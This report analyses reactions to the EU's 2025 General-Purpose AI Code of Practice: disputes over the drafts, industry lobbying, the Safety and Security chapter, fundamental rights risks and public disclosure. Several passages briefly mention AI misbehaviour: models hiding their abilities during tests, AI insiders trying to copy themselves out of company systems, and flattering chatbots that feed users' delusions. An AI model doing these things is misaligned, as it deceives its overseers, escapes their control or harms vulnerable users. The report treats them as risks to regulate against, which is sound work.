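# Reactions of AI safety and civil society groups to the EU's final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

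## The Code and the dispute over its drafts, September 2024 to early July 2025

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. AI safety organisations, human rights groups and members of the European Parliament had argued about the drafts for months before the Code was published, and much of their response to the final text that July continued that argument.

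### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider, meaning every company that develops a GPAI model and places it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers must draw up technical documentation, put a copyright policy in place, and publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also give information to the firms that build on their models. Open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation duties.

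Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers whose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The legal definition of systemic risk was central to the spring 2025 dispute. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities match or exceed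 those of the most advanced models. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has such capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent in capabilities or impact, based on criteria that include its number of users.

Article 55 does not specify which risks a company must test for, or what result is bad enough to hold a model back. EU product safety law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. No such standard existed for general-purpose AI models, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice in the meantime. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and prove its compliance some other way. The European Commission's *General-Purpose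 AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to the same notice, the duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones.

### Thirteen experts and three drafts

Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024. The AI Office had chosen thirteen chairs and vice-chairs and divided them into four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

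Participation is usually put at about 1,000 stakeholders from companies, universities, civil society and governments, but far fewer wrote in at any one stage. The experts counted 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 to the survey on the first draft and 336 to the survey on the second.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third followed on 11 March 2025, about a month later than planned. The Act called for a final text by 2 May, but none had appeared by then. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* reported that it was expected in early summer instead.

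Industry wanted a less demanding Code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", Google and Microsoft complained that it went beyond the Act, and trade bodies objected mainly to the provisions on copyright, transparency and external risk assessment. Some lawyers shared the concern about scope, and Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) took the same view. Copyright holders were just as unhappy with the Code, but wanted a stricter one. According to Fortune (2025), a coalition that included film producers, publishers, record companies and journalists said that no code would be better than the third draft.

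### The optional risk list

Rights groups objected to how an appendix to the third draft classified risks. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) listed four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or correct an autonomous model. A second list, "for potential consideration", covered risks to public safety, the environment, democratic processes, financial stability and fundamental rights. The fundamental rights category included discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

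Only one risk, large-scale illegal discrimination, dropped off the mandatory list in March, although critics often described the change as a demotion of all these risks from mandatory to optional. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had five risks on its mandatory list and already placed privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images in the second tier. The third draft weakened the commitment on those second-tier risks. Under the second draft, signatories would have committed to considering them when looking for further systemic risks. Under the third, a signatory had to take up a risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk, and only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

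A provider that foresaw a risk on the second list had to assess it, so "optional" was a slightly unfair description of the text. But the provider would decide what it foresaw, so the word may have been nearly accurate in practice. Signatories also had to define measurable levels of danger for each of the four risks on the first list, including at least one level they would treat as unacceptable. That step was optional for risks on the second list.

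The loss of the discrimination entry must have disappointed the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) had asked the drafters to widen the entry by dropping the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal".

The drafters gave two reasons. They wrote that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the displaced risks serious but found them "better addressed" in the AI Act's chapters on AI systems and in other EU laws, namely the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on personal data, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act on dominant tech firms.

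CDT's European office answered the second reason a week later, law by law, in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025):

- The rest of the AI Act mostly governs finished AI systems, and a product built on a systemic-risk model may fall outside the regulated categories altogether. Where it falls inside, its maker has to deal only with risks that it can reduce through the design of its own product or by supplying technical information, which is little help if the fault lies in the model underneath.
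- The Digital Services Act demands risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act binds only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it contains no fundamental rights assessment of any kind.
- The GDPR does reach some models, but case by case, and the European data protection authorities have left it largely to providers to work out which safeguards they need.

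This seems to be the strongest part of the case against the third draft. The drafters gave the point one sentence and did not explain how any of the laws they named would bind a company that only develops models. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) added a practical form of this objection in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Abuse images have turned up in the data used to train some models, and most training datasets are closed to outsiders, so the developer is often the only party that can find and remove such material, whatever duties the law puts on firms further down the chain.

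The legal argument over the first reason is more evenly balanced. CDT and its allies held that a model's reach can make a risk systemic, whether or not the risk comes from cutting-edge capabilities. But the drafters took the capabilities condition from the AI Act. Article 3(65) opens with the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which on a natural reading govern everything that follows, including fundamental rights.

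Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors illustrated an awkward consequence of that reading with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. R1 fell below the compute threshold on DeepSeek's figures, but the Commission could still have designated it as a systemic-risk model because it had many users. DeepSeek could then have signed the Code and left bias and harmful content unaddressed, even though the model's reach would have been the reason for regulating it. CDT also disputed the premise that rights risks are unrelated to capability, citing research that found larger language models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they get better at understanding the dialect.

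### The letters of March 2025

On 25 March the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) lists the signatories: Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament; the negotiators for the conservative, social democratic, liberal and green groups; and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states under the Spanish presidency. They objected that the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They wrote that this was never the intention of the agreement, and that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice after legislators had settled its text. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, but a court would probably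 start from the text of the Act, which is less clear than the letter.

Within days, sixteen civil society organisations and individuals signed *Civil society's urgent warning*, also addressed to Virkkunen. They included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe. They disputed another argument for the third draft, that it made compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already had. They replied that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to cover human rights or child abuse material, so the Code would have the same gaps. They added that external evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had itself selected, so a risk left out at the start would also escape outside testing.

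Two of the signatories, The Future Society and Pour Demain, are think tanks that work on the governance of advanced AI. In March, some safety and rights groups took a common position on the risk list, though safety groups and rights groups would later focus on different parts of the final text.

### Who had access to the drafters

A second complaint concerned the process. On 2 April the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the talks. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that it left over the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the tech industry's "overwhelming influence". Thibaut Bruttin, director general of Reporters Without Borders, said the draft had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information.

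The fullest account of that influence came at the end of April from two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on the groups' interviews with participants, several of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers they obtained that Google and Microsoft had sent to member state governments. Its main finding was that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes they had been promised.

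In the general meetings, those organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where others could upvote them. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

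The Commission denied all this. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states but said only that the chairs "plan" to hold workshops for civil society. There is a case for meeting separately with the companies that would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

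It is harder to establish whether access changed the text. The two groups' best evidence is that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. The copyright section shows the same pattern, with a duty to check third-party datasets for infringement becoming a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. These changes suggest that access had an effect, but the drafters had their own legal argument for moving discrimination to the optional list, and the study does not show that the lobbying papers persuaded them.

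The groups also looked into Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for instance, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. In June the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

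The US government also put pressure on the Commission, and in April its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that by the end of June a few leading US companies were getting bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year from the Commission, where he had at one time run its fundamental rights work. Amin Oueslati was a senior associate at The Future Society, which had signed the March letter, so the article is advocacy by people close to the dispute. They argued that the Commission had come to measure the Code's success by how many big companies signed it, which let those companies obtain weaker terms in exchange for signing. In their view, the Commission had no need to bargain because it could give the Code general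 validity across the EU without any signatures.

The closing plenary took place on 3 July 2025, three days after their article appeared. It came two months after the legal deadline and a month before the duties took effect.

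## Safety organisations on the Safety and Security chapter, July and August 2025

The Commission published the final Code a week after the closing plenary. Safety organisations wrote mostly about one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, which applies only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs had assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement published with the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The chapter was also much shorter than in the third draft. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), the final text dropped a commitment by larger companies to share best practices for testing models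 and reducing risks. It also dropped a separate commitment to research and adopt stricter security in line with the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

The most detailed praise came from SaferAI, an organisation that advises governments and companies on risk management and rates companies' safety policies. Two days after the Code was published, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos called it "a massive step in the right direction" in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, went through the chapter commitment by commitment in an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). Both compared each step with what companies were already doing.

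### One model through the cycle

Before releasing a model more capable than its existing ones, a company needs a Framework, the document that describes how it will assess and limit systemic risks across its models. Management must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the new model goes on the market, and the company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. Several developers already had policies of this kind, but Campos thought the requirement that a Framework be "state-of-the-art" would matter a lot, because the AI Office can raise that standard as research advances. Companies without a policy can use a public-domain Framework text from METR (2025), a research organisation that tests advanced models. The text follows the chapter's steps.

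While Heron is in training, the company runs quick tests at trigger points it chose in advance, such as each time the computing power used doubles. It must do the full assessment before release, starting by identifying risks. The chapter keeps the third draft's four mandatory risks, which it calls specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

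The company must also search for other systemic risks, a duty that mattered more to rights groups. But even the list of four went beyond existing practice, as Papadatos found no company policy that covered them all comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation and was incomplete on cyber offence, and Meta's left out loss of control. Campos thought Google DeepMind might have covered all four, but wasn't sure.

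For each risk, the company then writes scenarios. One for Heron might describe a small group with some laboratory training and the point at which the model's help would make a difference to them. Campos considered this a very big change. Almost no company except Meta had published such scenarios, and without them outsiders can't easily argue that a company has set its danger thresholds in the wrong place. But the AI Office will probably benefit more than outsiders, because the public summaries need only describe the assessment's results at a high level.

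The company then analyses the risks by testing Heron, modelling how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. Its testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a plausible attacker could, and must reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Campos hoped that this would end developers' habit of releasing models first and documenting them later. Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing its system card, the developer's report on safety tests, and OpenAI had done the same with a research tool built on its o3 model.

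SaferAI gave its highest praise to risk modelling and risk estimation. Papadatos wrote that companies usually compared test scores with a capability threshold without estimating the actual risk. Campos's example of a useful estimate was a 1 to 10% chance that someone misuses a model with given safeguards to kill more than a thousand people. The chapter's wording is much weaker. A developer could call a risk "moderate", which the chapter lists as an example of an estimate. But developers must also use state-of-the-art estimation methods, so a label alone might stop being enough if numerical methods mature. SaferAI is not quite a neutral judge, because it develops such methods itself.

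Independent external evaluators must test Heron too, which Papadatos welcomed as an answer to the worry that companies were "grading their own homework". The chapter has two exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one on the market before the Code or one that has already been through the full process. It can also proceed without external evaluators if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

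The exception for safer models is sensible, because it spares the company from repeating everything for a smaller, weaker version of Heron but would not cover Heron itself, which outperforms the company's earlier models. The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse, because few people have the expertise and the company makes the first judgement about who qualifies, though it must justify that judgement to the AI Office. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that had signed the March letter, had welcomed changes in an earlier draft that made it harder for providers to excuse themselves from external assessment. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI asked for more guidance on external evaluation and a safe harbour for evaluators (protection from legal action over their testing). The chapter bars retaliation against evaluators whom the company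 selects for access to a model after release, provided that they follow certain rules, such as giving the company notice before they publish, but it does not extend this protection to researchers whom the company did not select.

The company must now decide whether Heron's risks are acceptable. For each specified risk, its Framework must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that Heron has not reached. The decision must include a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has made them acceptable.

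Papadatos valued the tiers because companies would have to set them in advance, not around the time of release, when a delay is expensive. Campos thought this step changed less than the others, but welcomed the requirement to stop. Anthropic's policy allowed temporary safeguards if a model crossed a threshold before the long-term ones were ready, and Campos read the chapter as ruling that out. That reading seems optimistic, because the chapter has no rule against a company arguing that its temporary safeguards make the risk acceptable.

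Papadatos's main reservation about this step was that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. He compared this with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. No regulator has set such a limit for AI. Papadatos accepted that setting one for every risk would be difficult while the field's methods are so young, but he wanted later rules to work towards explicit limits.

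Suppose the company finds that Heron gives too much help with pathogens. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or restrict access to vetted users, as long as the safeguards hold up against people who try to break them. The company must also protect the model from theft. It sets a Security Goal that lists the attackers it expects to withstand, which must include insiders and non-state groups. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders can include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

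Campos called this "a very big deal", mainly because of insider threats. Anthropic had dropped some of these threats from its own standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspected that the company was also not ready to meet the old standard.

### Reports and incidents

The company records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why Heron's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by external evaluators. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. Campos liked the random samples, which let a regulator check test results easily without forcing companies to hand over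 everything. He also singled out the duty to specify how the model should behave, since without a written specification nobody can say that a model has misbehaved.

The commitment on internal governance surprised Campos most. He described the chapter as mandating an executive responsible for each risk and a committee that oversees them, which slightly overstates the requirement. Signatories must allocate responsibility for systemic risk throughout the organisation. They are presumed to have done so if they adopt the structure he described, but they could choose another.

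Suppose that a month after release, criminals use Heron to break into a hospital's network. The company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline is two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

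Partnership on AI welcomed incident reporting, and Campos again used aviation to explain its value. He said engineers had concentrated on mechanical failures until they learned from accident reports how often the cause was a person who was tired, stressed or drunk. He also valued the requirement that companies explain what they did about an incident. The AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 then set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities. Somebody later tested the addresses and, as Campos remembered it, almost none of the companies fixed the problems.

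### Models that stay inside the company

Papadatos also wrote that the Code does not cover models used only inside a company, because the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. He considered this a crucial gap in addressing the risk of losing control of AI. A company could have its most capable model do AI research for months before anyone outside sees it, or could decide never to sell it.

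The chapter's wording is less clear-cut. A signatory's Framework must take into account the models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells. The rule on unacceptable risk applies to "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model, and the glossary's definition of use includes use by the signatory. The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If Heron spends four months on internal research before release, the chapter as written covers those months.

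But most of the duties that outsiders could check depend on release. A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and that release also triggers the Model Report. If the company never releases Heron, no external evaluator has to see it, and the AI Office might learn of it only through the report on another model that Heron helped to build. It is also doubtful that the AI Office could enforce the broader wording against such a model, since the Code is a way of complying with duties that the Act places on companies that put models on the market. So Papadatos was largely right about the practical effect, although his description of the text was too sweeping.

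### The Future Society's four objections

The Future Society, a think tank that had signed the March letter, was far more critical of the final text. It objected that Model Reports would reach the AI Office only after release, that whistleblower protection was weak, that companies did not have to prepare emergency plans, and that providers had too much discretion.

The objection about timing needs some qualification, because the chapter allows a full report after release only as an exception. A signatory must create the Model Report before release and give the AI Office access "by the time" the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers the company to be acting in good faith, but the company must still immediately send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

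Yet the AI Office has no period for reviewing the report before the model's public release. If Heron launches on a Monday, the company can deliver the report that same morning. The Framework should arrive about a week earlier, but it describes the company's general method and need not include Heron's test results. The Ada Lovelace Institute had hoped the drafters would strengthen the provisions for sharing information before deployment, so that more risks would come to light in time. The Future Society therefore had a good point on substance, because the company must finish its own assessment before release but the AI Office doesn't have to review it by then.

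The whistleblower objection is correct. Signatories must "promote a healthy risk culture", and the chapter lists seven example indicators of one. The last is not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, and another is telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy. A company could presumably satisfy the measure through other indicators, such as staff surveys and clear messages from its leaders. The EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies, but the chairs themselves described protection for AI whistleblowers as a gap in the law and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. Risto Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* in December 2025 that the Commission had launched a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act to the AI Office, though the tool doesn't by itself protect people who use it from being fired.

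SaferAI agreed with The Future Society on this. Campos called the missing requirement "one of the biggest failures" of the Code. He said the protections were in three drafts but were removed from the final version, probably because large companies objected, though he said he was guessing. The protections seem to have been weakened more gradually, since the Ada Lovelace Institute had already described those in an earlier draft of the Code as "seemingly stripped back".

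The Future Society was also right about emergency plans. A signatory must track serious incidents, investigate their causes and report what it has done or intends to do in response. It must restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, and it needs a security team that can handle breaches of its own systems. None of these duties requires a company to plan in advance who can shut down a model that is causing harm, how fast, and whom they must warn. The chapter's recitals mention the need for processes before an incident happens, but only so that companies don't lose the information they will later have to report. A company could hardly meet a two-day reporting deadline without some preparation, but it would only have to prepare to write the report.

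Companies choose their own risk tiers, safety margins, security goals and trigger points for testing. The third draft required at least one tier that the company would treat as unacceptable. The final text loosened this requirement to at least one tier that the model has not reached, and an explanation of how the company uses its tiers to judge acceptability. Heron's developer could therefore define a higher tier, list the safeguards it would add if the model reached it, and never name a level of capability at which it would stop. Papadatos's statement that companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable fits the draft better than the final text.

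Campos offered a reasonable defence of this flexibility, arguing that the chapter sets goals and lets companies choose the best means, and that the measures are hard to game because each serves a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable. This approach works only if someone competent reads the companies' justifications and rejects the bad ones. The chairs seem to have worried about this too, because they asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit technical experts faster and at higher pay.

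### Different yardsticks

SaferAI and The Future Society largely agreed about what the chapter requires, and differed mainly in what they compared it with. Papadatos, like The Future Society, complained about discretion. But SaferAI compared the chapter with company practice, and because some developers had no safety policy at all, it could see nearly every commitment as an improvement. The Future Society compared it with the earlier drafts and the aims of the Act. In June, Nemitz and The Future Society's Oueslati had written that giving US companies privileged access went against the Act's intent to serve European citizens. By this standard, each provision that the drafters removed counts as a loss. On whistleblowing, Campos also compared the final text with the drafts, and he reached the same verdict as The Future Society, in terms at least as harsh.

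The Future of Life Institute argued mainly against the campaign for delay. On 10 July, hours before the Code appeared, Uuk, the institute's head of EU policy, and Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Brando Benifei, published *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). They wrote that the Code had "already been substantially weakened" and shared the complaint about provider-only workshops. A week earlier, the heads of 46 companies had asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, and a group of startup founders and investors had called the Code incomplete. Caroli and Uuk replied that the obligations came from the Act, which companies had been able to read for a year, and that the strictest ones would affect only a handful of firms.

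The institute's article argued that the rules were feasible because little would change. It pointed out that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had itself acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. SaferAI, by contrast, praised the chapter for how much would change. Both can be true, since many companies already did some of what the chapter requires and, according to SaferAI, none did all of it. The article appeared before the final chapter was public, so it is better evidence of the institute's opposition to a pause than of its opinion of that chapter. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published on 30 July, called the Code "a clear framework" and otherwise only described it.

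*AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, noted that the Code formalises practices that parts of the safety community had long advocated, such as published safety frameworks and system cards. It suggested that similar legislation in the United States "may no longer be a priority for AI safety", since the leading companies would very likely comply with the Code. This assumes that companies will behave elsewhere as they do in Europe, and that the Code covers most of what an American law would. Campos disagreed with at least the second assumption. He wanted other jurisdictions, including the United States, to go further on public transparency, and thought it would be very valuable for somebody else to pass the whistleblower protections that the Code lacked.

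## Rights groups and lawmakers on the risk list, public disclosure and the process

During the spring, rights groups had focused on a different part of the Safety and Security chapter, the list of risks that companies must assess. The drafters dropped the optional list from the final text but did not add fundamental rights to the four specified risks. Instead, signatories must follow a set procedure to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

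### Fundamental rights in the final text

Measure 2.1, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". Appendix 1.1 gives signatories five types of risk to consider: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon when compiling the list of risks", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and public mental health, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic risks of their model.

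The examples cover the abuse material and intimate images that *Civil society's urgent warning* raised in the spring. They also cover much of what the negotiators had listed in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), such as election manipulation, discrimination and restrictions on freedom of information.

A rights risk that qualifies under this procedure receives almost the same treatment as the risk of a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The main exception is that the company can use other criteria if measurable tiers don't suit the risk.

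Many rights risks may still not qualify as systemic, however. Appendix 1.2 lists the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, and the first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A model's reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. Suppose Heron ranks job applications lower when the applicant's name sounds foreign. The company must consider discrimination when it draws up its first list of risks. But if much weaker models do the same, it can argue that the risk isn't specific to Heron's advanced capabilities and drop it before writing any scenarios. Under the third draft, the company could have left out discrimination simply by not foreseeing it. Now it must consider the risk and describe in the Model Report how it did so, which at least lets the AI Office challenge its reasoning.

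The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs would probably side with the company. In a statement issued with the text, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the legal definition and asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the obligations only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". A rights group could reply that the chapter itself lists "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The AI Office will have to choose between these readings, and its choice matters more for fundamental rights than the new procedure does.

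CDT Europe welcomed the change in a reaction that ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance* dates to 11 July. It had good reason to, since companies could no longer treat the whole category as optional. But in March CDT had objected to the drafters' demand for a "cause-and-effect relationship" between high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, and the final appendix keeps that demand. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin was less enthusiastic but more accurate when it wrote that the final version "tries to split the difference", because the list of four risks still excludes fundamental rights while the wider search for risks includes them.

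Other groups read the Code more generously than its text justifies. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI and contributed to the drafting, wrote in *GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code no longer treats rights risks as secondary. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, wrote that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks. This is incorrect, because a company must assess the four specified risks whatever its search for other risks finds. They also recommended adding discrimination to the appendix, where it already appears. But they were right that the wider search could matter in practice. Their example was mental health, which none of the four specified risks obviously covers. They noted that chatbots that flatter and agree with their users had in some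 cases contributed to delusions and self-harm.

### Outside evaluators and acceptable risk

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had wanted the Code to help people tell authentic media from AI-generated media. Bruna Martins dos Santos, its policy and advocacy manager, called the final version more balanced than the drafts but was still concerned that the private sector's interests had come first. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS praises the Code for requiring independent red-teaming (adversarial testing), external stress-testing and third-party audits, though one paragraph earlier it regrets that a "more robust third‑party evaluation requirement" is missing.

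The text supports the regret more than the praise. The chapter requires external evaluation, except for safer models and when a company's search for evaluators fails, so the requirement could be more robust. It doesn't require third-party audits. A company needs external assurance about its risk management only "as appropriate", and independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate. WITNESS also welcomed "publicly accessible documentation" of a model's architecture and design choices. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies give this information to authorities on request and to the firms that build on their models. The public gets only the training-data summary that the Act itself requires.

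ALLAI welcomed the external evaluation rule but objected to its exceptions, because models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them and where. The exception for safer models is stricter than this objection suggests. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (within a negligible margin), and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Torchio and Goodger added that companies want each new release to stand out from the last, which may make external evaluation the norm anyway.

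ALLAI objected most fundamentally to the idea of acceptable systemic risk, maintaining that all systemic risks are inherently unacceptable. It saw no reason other than profit to release a model shown to be capable of easing the development of biological weapons or scaling up discrimination. It was glad that the drafters had removed the "unacceptable" tier, which SaferAI's Papadatos had valued as a line that companies would draw in advance. ALLAI thought the tier set too high a threshold for harm, since a dangerous model could advance until it was about to cross it.

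This position is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them. A model with enough biological knowledge to be dangerous may also be useful in medicine, and good safeguards can make the remaining danger small. ALLAI's stronger objection was that companies, which profit from a release, also set the criteria for it. It proposed that they at least be required to show how a risky model benefits the public. The chapter calls for a detailed justification for accepting the risks, but a company can write one without mentioning any benefit.

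### What companies must publish

At the closing plenary on 3 July, the Commission presented the main changes to the Code and told participants that the provisions on public transparency had no legal basis in the AI Act. Six organisations and four individuals protested the next day in an open letter (European Writers' Council, *Code of Practice*, 2025). The signatories included SaferAI, The Future Society and Pour Demain, so safety groups and authors shared this complaint. They asked the Commission to return to the second or third draft's approach to public transparency.

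Their legal arguments were uneven. They cited the Act's general aim of promoting trustworthy AI and a "right to information" in the EU treaties, but neither has much bearing on a company's safety documents. They also cited Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, a different instrument from the Code of Practice. Article 56 supports their case more because it calls for codes of practice to cover the management of systemic risks "including the documentation thereof", but this wording does not require companies to publish that documentation.

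The signatories' practical argument was better. They said that companies expose people to risks those people never agreed to, and that outsiders who can read the safety documents may spot mistakes or prepare defences. Companies already have to write the documents for the AI Office, so the signatories called the added burden of publishing them minor. There would be little extra paperwork, but full Model Reports also contain trade secrets and details of safeguards that would be useful to an attacker. The signatories suggested access on request as a minimum, but that would not solve this problem, because anyone who obtained a report could pass it on.

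The text the Commission released a week later does contain a publication duty, in Measure 10.2. Signatories will publish summarised versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer.

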